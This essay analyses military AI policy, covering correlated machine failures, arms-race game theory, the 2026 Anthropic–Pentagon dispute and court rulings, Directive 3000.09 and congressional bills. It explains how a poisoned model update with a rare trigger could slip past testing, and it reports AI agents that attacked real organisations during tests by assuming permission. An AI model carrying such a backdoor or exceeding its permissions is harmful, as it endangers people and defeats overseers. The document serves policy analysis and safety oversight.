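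They would settle the question by testing whether empowered AI can beat the best human experts in simulated battles full of uncertainty. Developers would conclude that it can't only after repeated failures, probably over decades and at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which makes their prediction very hard to refute. Beating the best experts is also an incomplete standard, because a machine can outperform people in nearly every test and still be the more dangerous choice.

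### The average day and the worst day

Imagine 1,000 units run by people, each of which makes one important decision a day. Each has a 2% chance of making a serious error, and the errors are independent. The average is

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 errors a day

Now replace them with 1,000 identical machines that work perfectly except for one shared flaw. On any day there is a 1% chance that conditions trigger the flaw, and then every machine fails together. The average is

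0.01 × 1,000 = 10 errors a day

| | Human-run units | Identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 20 | 10 |
| Most days | about 11 to 29 | 0 |
| The worst day in 100, roughly | about 30 | 1,000 |

The machines are twice as good on average. They would also look better than that for a long time, because they have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 days without a failure. The human units would almost never make more than 40 errors in a day, because many separate people would have to have bad luck at once.

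If an error does the same harm whenever it happens, only the average matters, and an army should choose the machines. This might be true of 1,000 supply robots that occasionally deliver a crate to the wrong place. But 1,000 failures on the same day can do more harm than 1,000 failures spread over months. A country might lose its whole air defence in an afternoon, or a rival might mistake 1,000 wrongful attacks for the start of a war.

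Let D be this additional harm, measured in ordinary errors. The machines then do an average daily harm of 10 + 0.01 × D, compared with 20 for the people. The two are equal when D is 1,000, so if failing all at once adds more harm than 1,000 separate errors would, the people are the better choice even though they make twice as many mistakes.

Real people are less independent than this. They learn from the same manuals and work from the same databases, so one wrong label can mislead all of them. Machines also face different conditions in different places, so a fault might affect only some of them. The gap between people and machines is therefore probably smaller than in the example, though it seems to run in the same direction.

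The army could also reduce the worst case without giving up the machines. If it divided them into ten groups of 100, each with independently developed software and its own 1% chance of failing on a given day, the average would still be 10 errors a day. Some group would fail on nearly 10% of days, but usually only 100 machines would fail together. Or if the machines acted one after another and a supervisor could stop them after 50 errors, a bad day would produce 50 errors instead of 1,000. Both measures have drawbacks. Separate software costs more to write and maintain, and Hegseth's plan to field hundreds of thousands of autonomous systems, and eventually millions, creates pressure to standardise.

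### Whether rivals make restraint too costly

A government that accepted the case for limits might still feel unable to adopt them if its rivals did not. Ernst told the May hearing that China and Russia faced fewer governance issues over autonomous weapons than the United States did. Hill and Gerras argue that "simple game theory" will push both countries to develop empowered AI, despite any reservations they share with the West.

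The game theory is simple enough to write down. Suppose a country gains an advantage A if it fields an autonomous weapon and its rival doesn't, and suffers an equal loss if only the rival has one. If both have it, the advantages cancel out. Whoever fields the weapon also pays R, the expected cost to itself of accidents, such as shooting down its own aircraft. The results for the country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival fields the weapon |
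|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −A |
| Country fields the weapon | A − R | −R |

Suppose A is 10 and R is 3. If the rival holds back, fielding the weapon gains 7 instead of 0. If the rival fields it, fielding it too cuts the loss from 10 to 3. Fielding is better either way, so both countries do it, and both end up at −3 when they could have had 0. In this case, a country that holds back alone is worse off, but a treaty that both sides kept would benefit both.

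But if the weapon is so unreliable that R is 12, each country does better without it, whatever the other does. A country that fields it gets −2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −12 instead of −10 if the rival fields it too. Copying a rival's unreliable weapon would then be a mistake.

The arms-race argument therefore depends on how useful and how reliable a weapon is, and both will differ between a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts people in a city. Governments may also overestimate A because they fear a rival, or underestimate R because a weapon has had no accidents in its short record. R also leaves out harm to foreign civilians, so a government that considered only its own losses would field dangerous weapons too readily.

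A country doesn't always have to answer a weapon with the same kind of weapon. At the hearing, Senator Gary Peters said that lasers and other directed-energy weapons would probably be the main defence against drone swarms. These defences may need to fire automatically, but they would fire at drones, not people.

Hill and Gerras's claim about authoritarian rulers also has two sides. A ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer machines that can't join a coup, but he would also have good reason to fear an army that a software fault, or whoever controlled the software, could turn against him.

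Past arms control gives some support to both camps. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships before getting the crews to safety. The rule made submarines much less useful, and both sides abandoned it in the Second World War. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme. But in 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. Moral objections can therefore stop a weapon, especially when armies would lose little by giving it up.

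Rivals have also limited weapons they valued highly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals although neither trusted the other. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who has proposed a law requiring human decisions on nuclear launches, said at the hearing that Americans had not waited to trust the Soviet Union before starting arms control. She added that China's willingness to do bad things was no reason to go without rules.

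Hill and Gerras want arms control too. They think it will probably fail to prevent empowered AI but could still prevent a destabilising race and stop systems without safety controls from spreading. They also think a country needs arms of its own to take part in the negotiations, and conclude that "we may need to enable the robot apocalypse if we want to avert it". Nuclear history fits the idea that rivals bargain more seriously when both have the weapon, but the ban on blinding lasers shows that they don't always need to have a weapon before agreeing to limit it.

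The comparison with nuclear treaties is weakest on verification. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's approval to attack. An army could also remove that requirement overnight with a software update. Limits that outsiders can observe, such as a ban on placing certain weapons near a border, would be easier to check than a promise about what the software does.

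## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, saying they were not reliable enough. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. The dispute led to lawsuits in two courts, and the courts disagreed. It is the clearest case so far of someone using the argument for limits to keep AI out of a particular military role.

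### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, versions of the model made for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

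That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

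### A claim about reliability

Amodei (2026) answered publicly the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

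This argument is about reliability, and it doesn't require a machine to rebel or to have goals of its own. An engine maker would be making the same kind of claim if it refused to approve its engine for long flights over the ocean. The fourth premise of the argument for limits is that testing and shutdown can't make the risk small enough. Amodei was in effect applying that premise to one role and to present-day models. His objection would no longer apply if later models became reliable enough and somebody built the "proper guardrails" that he said did not yet exist.

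The statement doesn't include a target failure rate or a test for a model to pass, so the Pentagon had no way to tell when a model would be reliable enough to satisfy Anthropic.

Other parts of Anthropic's position would still apply if AI became more reliable. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because AI can assemble scattered records, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a full picture of anyone's life, and the law has not caught up. A more capable model would make that problem worse. In an essay published in January, he had also called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". An abusive government could do more harm with more reliable weapons.

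Anthropic's limit on weapons was also narrow. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to plan operations or analyse intelligence, as long as people made the decisions. Neither of the two prohibitions ruled out using Claude to rank targets, which it reportedly did in the war with Iran. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended largely on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

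### The Pentagon's case for any lawful use

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that authority over the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

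This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can pass laws, but nobody elected Amodei. If the Pentagon accepted one supplier's conditions, others could add their own, and one might refuse to let its software help defend a particular ally. A commander with 20 suppliers would then have to plan around 20 sets of rules.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, had more practical objections. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A crew facing an approaching missile could not wait for a company to answer the phone. This is a good objection to that arrangement, although a flat prohibition wouldn't involve a call.

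Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. This complaint is weaker evidence of a veto, because Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

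Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". She added that the Pentagon had publicly denied intending to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from targeting decisions. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, at least for the time being. But its intentions could change, and Michael wants to update the directive on human judgment, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself, so a clause allowing any lawful use could permit more in future than it does now. Congress could set firmer limits, and MeriTalk reported that three Democratic senators had introduced bills to do so.

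Anthropic accepted much of the Pentagon's principle. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also recognised its right to choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in court in May, saying that if the model didn't meet its needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

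The case for elected control therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy its AI elsewhere, but it needed a further argument to justify stopping its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

### The supplier as a security risk

The Pentagon feared that a supplier could use its control over a model to make the model fail in battle. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

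The government moved away from the most alarming version of this claim during the lawsuits. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Claude does not change once installed on the Pentagon's systems. The company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. On 17 March Michael still thought Anthropic was reasonably likely to shut off or alter Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" version in future.

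A poisoned update is possible in principle, and ordinary testing would be a weak defence. If a supplier trained a model to fail only on a trigger that appears in one request in a million, a Pentagon test of 10,000 typical requests would have only about a 1% chance of including the trigger. But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

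The Pentagon's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It kept using Anthropic's models to support the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It may have done so partly because replacing software during a war takes time; Hegseth had allowed six months for the change.

The argument that later succeeded on appeal relies on Claude's refusals, not on sabotage. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals with the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon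 could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the same point in terms of "operational uncertainty". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

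The Pentagon worried that a weapon might not attack when ordered, which is almost the reverse of the fear of runaway AI. Anthropic's concern was that it might attack something nobody had authorised it to attack. Either failure could kill an air-defence crew, and both are possible because training shapes a model in ways its users can't fully inspect. If the Pentagon is right that Claude might fail to engage, that is another reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted.

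### What the courts decided

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The government normally reserves the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

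Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because it was challenging designations under two laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
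| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

The early rulings differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It described the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial and did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

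In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which attributed the increased risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company had worked under the same two limits for two years without anyone calling it a threat. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first, and that a company arguing openly about contract terms was not an adversary planning sabotage. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

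The appeals court reached the opposite result, largely because of the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks, and that the company's reasons don't matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". The majority also allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing each use separately.

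Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage mentioned just before it. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

The breadth of that reading is a good reason to doubt it. National Law Review points out that the government could apply it to any software company that sends updates or can cut off customers who don't pay. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested a narrower purpose.

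The two rulings on the designations can both stand because the laws differ, but the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. It reasoned that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and removed it only when the company refused a contract term. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, calls this finding inconsistent with Lin's findings. Michael's memo is strong evidence for Lin's view, since it lists the company's public statements among the reasons.

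Michael's later explanation fits the appeals court's view better. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because of its terms of service. According to Freedom Bunker, he said the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had allowed the military. Michael may have meant the stricter terms for ordinary commercial customers.

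Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

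Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though it is unclear whether this includes uses such as accounting software that runs on Claude.

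The courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier that thinks its model is not reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, and neither case depended on whether Anthropic was right about Claude.

### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. By then OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to contracts allowing the Pentagon to use their models for all lawful purposes, according to Nolan. At that point the military could use ChatGPT only for less sensitive work, while xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in some classified settings.

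Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 26 February that the company would seek the same limits as Anthropic on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when it negotiated over classified work. OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon around the time that Anthropic's deadline passed. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His judgement needs some caution, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss. But a safety layer that could block lawful uses would be open to the same objection that the Pentagon made to Anthropic, and one that couldn't would not limit autonomous weapons.

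Many employees at these companies wanted firmer limits. More than 100 Google workers asked for similar restrictions on the military's use of Gemini, and over 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The letter argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in.

The main weakness of limits set by a single supplier is that they don't bind other suppliers. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another developer's model, which might be no more reliable.

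### How the agent incidents affected the dispute

Amodei made his claim about reliability roughly five months before Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had attacked real people and organisations during tests. Those incidents strengthen his claim, though only indirectly, because no model controlled a weapon. An autonomous weapon that explained away evidence or assumed it had permission, as some of those models did, could treat a surrendering soldier as a threat or take an unclear order as approval to attack.

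The incidents also damaged Anthropic's credibility as a judge of safety. The company has admitted a mistake in how it trained Mythos 5. An official who already resented taking advice from a supplier could reasonably ask why Anthropic had not controlled its own tests first. But this criticism doesn't make Claude any more suitable for weapons, since it suggests that even the model's own developers could not predict what it would do.

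Anthropic's opponents have used its own warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November the America First Policy Institute urged the appeals court not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world. If these models are as dangerous as Anthropic says, the government has a stronger interest in controlling how it uses them. In February, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, drew the opposite conclusion from the company's warnings. He told Nolan that forcing companies to allow life-and-death uses that they themselves call unreliable would set "a very dangerous precedent".

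The incidents give the Pentagon little reason to single out Anthropic. OpenAI had a similar incident that summer, and the Pentagon still offers ChatGPT to its staff.

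## The rules adopted, proposed and refused

Unlike Anthropic's limits, rules that apply to every supplier and every commander have to come from governments, through national policy, laws or treaties.

A ban keeps AI out of a role, such as deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. A condition allows the role but sets requirements, for example that a weapon must pass certain tests or that an operator must be able to stop it. A duty to report applies only after something has gone wrong, but it may help prevent the next accident. Most of the rules now in force are conditions, and they were written mainly with malfunctioning weapons in mind.

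### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

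The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS in June 2026 (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the Pentagon can approve such weapons.

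Semi-autonomous weapons face lighter rules. These weapons attack only an individual target or specific group that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific group, so a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, while one sent to attack a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous.

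Some cases are harder to classify. The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was supposed to fly to one gas station and find a target there, most likely propane tanks. If an American operator launched a similar drone, a lawyer could argue that the tanks at that station were a specific group the operator had selected. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them, and points out that people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

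One of the directive's stated purposes is to reduce unintended engagements, which it defines to include unacceptable levels of harm to nearby civilians. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator.

This is the directive's most direct protection against a runaway weapon. It would stop a drone that drifted out of its assigned area, but not one that stayed inside the area and mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one, because the software would have no sign that anything was wrong.

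The Pentagon relies on testing to guard against that kind of error. Weapons have to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and testers have to look for unexpected behaviour. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys, coding errors and human mistakes among the causes of failure, but it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive puts a senior official in charge of setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but contains no figures itself. Without a figure, a tester can't work out how many clean trials a weapon needs.

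The controls must also be clear to trained operators and show the system's state, which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. A rule like this might have helped in 2003, when an operator switched a Patriot battery to "ready" in preparation and it fired at once.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. A substantial change to a weapon's software, targets or environment can require both approvals again. Under this rule, a weapon that kept learning in the field could come to behave differently from the version the officials approved, without anyone submitting a new version for review.

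Some autonomous weapons don't need the review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people. This makes sense because a crew has so little time to stop an incoming missile. But the exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery, even though a Patriot's 2003 shootdown of a Hornet is the weapon malfunction that comes closest to runaway AI. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's design and testing requirements.

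The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The Pentagon would most want to skip the review during a war, when an enemy would also be trying hardest to make the weapon fail.

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the Pentagon's review or would do so. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the review works or whether it has ever stopped a weapon.

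### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes most of the AI agents that have caused trouble so far. The agents in the British test of July 2026 were carrying out cyberattacks, and the directive would not cover a military agent that did the same job or one that redirected supplies.

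Targeting software probably falls outside the directive too. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions that find and rank targets, but only as part of a weapon system. Maven combines data and recommends targets for many weapons, so the Pentagon could reasonably decide that it is not a weapon itself. In that case, the directive's requirements for testing and clear displays would not have applied to the software that passed on the wrong label for the school in Minab.

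The directive does not require anyone to study how two automated forces might provoke each other and escalate a conflict, and the review covers one weapon at a time. Testers could still look for dangerous reactions between an American weapon and an imitation of an enemy's automated system, and the requirement to test against adaptive enemies would support that.

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles that cover its AI capabilities generally. One of them, called "governable", requires the Pentagon to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Senior review enforces this principle for most autonomous weapons, but not for AI agents or planning tools.

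### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States took the same idea to other governments in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing countries agree that they should have safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

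The declaration covers all military AI, including agents and decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But it is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the countries that endorse it.

Deactivation also helps only if somebody notices the problem and the order can reach the system. In the British test, noticing the problem took far longer than stopping the agents. In Minab, being able to switch off Maven would have made no difference, because nobody who relied on it knew the label was wrong. A drone without a radio link can't receive an order, so its makers would have to build in a timer or some other automatic limit.

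In a flash war, each side's weapons might be behaving as their designers intended, so neither side would see the "unintended behaviour" that is supposed to prompt a shutdown.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update.

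The memorandum itself sets some conditions for all AI in national security work. Agencies must ensure that their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition comes fairly close to the operational standard for loss of control, and it covers agents and targeting software as well as weapons. But it doesn't require the correction to come in time to prevent harm.

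The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that the forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Trump signed the memorandum a few months after the dispute with Anthropic became public, and these passages look like a response to that dispute.

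This rule has a good safety reason, since a supplier that could switch off an air-defence system would endanger the soldiers behind it. But the developer may be the first to discover a serious fault. Suppose a company learns from another customer that its model attacks outside systems when a task is blocked. It could warn the Pentagon, but it could not turn the model off or repair it until officials agreed. That is acceptable if officials can decide within minutes, but a wait of weeks would be dangerous. An emergency procedure agreed beforehand would solve most of the problem.

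The Pentagon had already changed its doctrine on choosing targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, a version approved in April anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The document also warns that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges the need for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

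A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the new chapter describes the future. But if the military makes this change, the person watching the system will need to notice a bad decision quickly, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people sometimes fail to.

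Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what was going into the new version of Directive 3000.09. He told NOTUS that removing people from these decisions would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he expected the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should write the role of human judgment into law. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, doubted that any policy could stay current for more than about six months.

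### The bills in Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time, but it cannot change a law without Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. Its rules therefore mostly cover how to use these technologies.

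| Provision in the Senate committee's draft | Kind of rule | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Ban | Escalation |
| Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its action | Condition | Weapon malfunction |
| Fail-safes must let people take manual control | Condition | Weapon malfunction |
| The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets | Condition | Approval without real control |
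| The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Duty to report | Any of the four, after the event |

The draft would also turn the directive's senior review into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The provisions in the table make this phrase more specific, but the draft doesn't specify how much a person must know about a target or how long they must have to consider it, so an officer who approved a target every minute might satisfy the requirement.

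The rule on supervision may be much stricter. Read literally, it would exclude a drone that flies and attacks without any link to its operator, because nobody could supervise it or end its attack. The committee may not have intended this, since it also wants the Pentagon to use more autonomous weapons. A timer that ends the mission might satisfy the rule, and whether it does would matter a great deal to an army whose drone links are heavily jammed.

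Conditions also depend on people checking that they are met. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that these systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Before the error at Minab, similar cuts had weakened the safeguard that might have caught it.

The repository may be the most useful provision for finding out how often systems run away. Near misses happen more often than serious accidents and can reveal the same fault earlier. To take invented figures, suppose a weapon averages one fatal mistake and 30 near misses per 10,000 uses. After 1,000 uses, there is about a 10% chance that it has made a fatal mistake and a 95% chance that it has had at least one near miss. Engineers can look for the fault before it kills anyone if crews report near misses to the repository, which they won't do if they expect to be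 punished.

The House of Representatives has its own version of this idea, which MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes as a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development and buying to everyday use. It would cover AI systems in general, so an agent that exceeded its instructions on an office network should count. But reporting can only work if staff know when they have used AI, which the Pentagon has not always known.

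Several Democrats introduced rival bills in the weeks before the committee finished its draft. The committee took most of its wording from one by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and it used substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand had separate proposals. The committee's draft is less specific about protecting Americans from surveillance than the other senators' proposals are.

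One of the competing proposals, the AI Guardrails Act, includes a waiver, so the military could still put AI in a banned role if it got permission. Such a waiver is useful in an emergency that lawmakers didn't foresee, but it would badly weaken the ban if officials could renew it indefinitely or keep it secret from Congress.

None of this is law yet. On 14 July, the Senate failed to get the votes to begin debating its bill. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the military action against Iran and the amount of spending, not to the provisions on AI. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). The bill was still unsettled in early December.

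If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that wrote the draft. The rules on AI would therefore have a good chance of returning in the next bill. Trump could still veto that bill, and in the meantime the Pentagon could issue a new directive with weaker standards.

### Nuclear launch and escalation

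The prohibition on nuclear launch is the clearest ban in the Senate's draft. Members of both parties had sought a similar one in 2023. It would restrict the armed forces very little, because no American commander is asking for software that can start a nuclear war, and because President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

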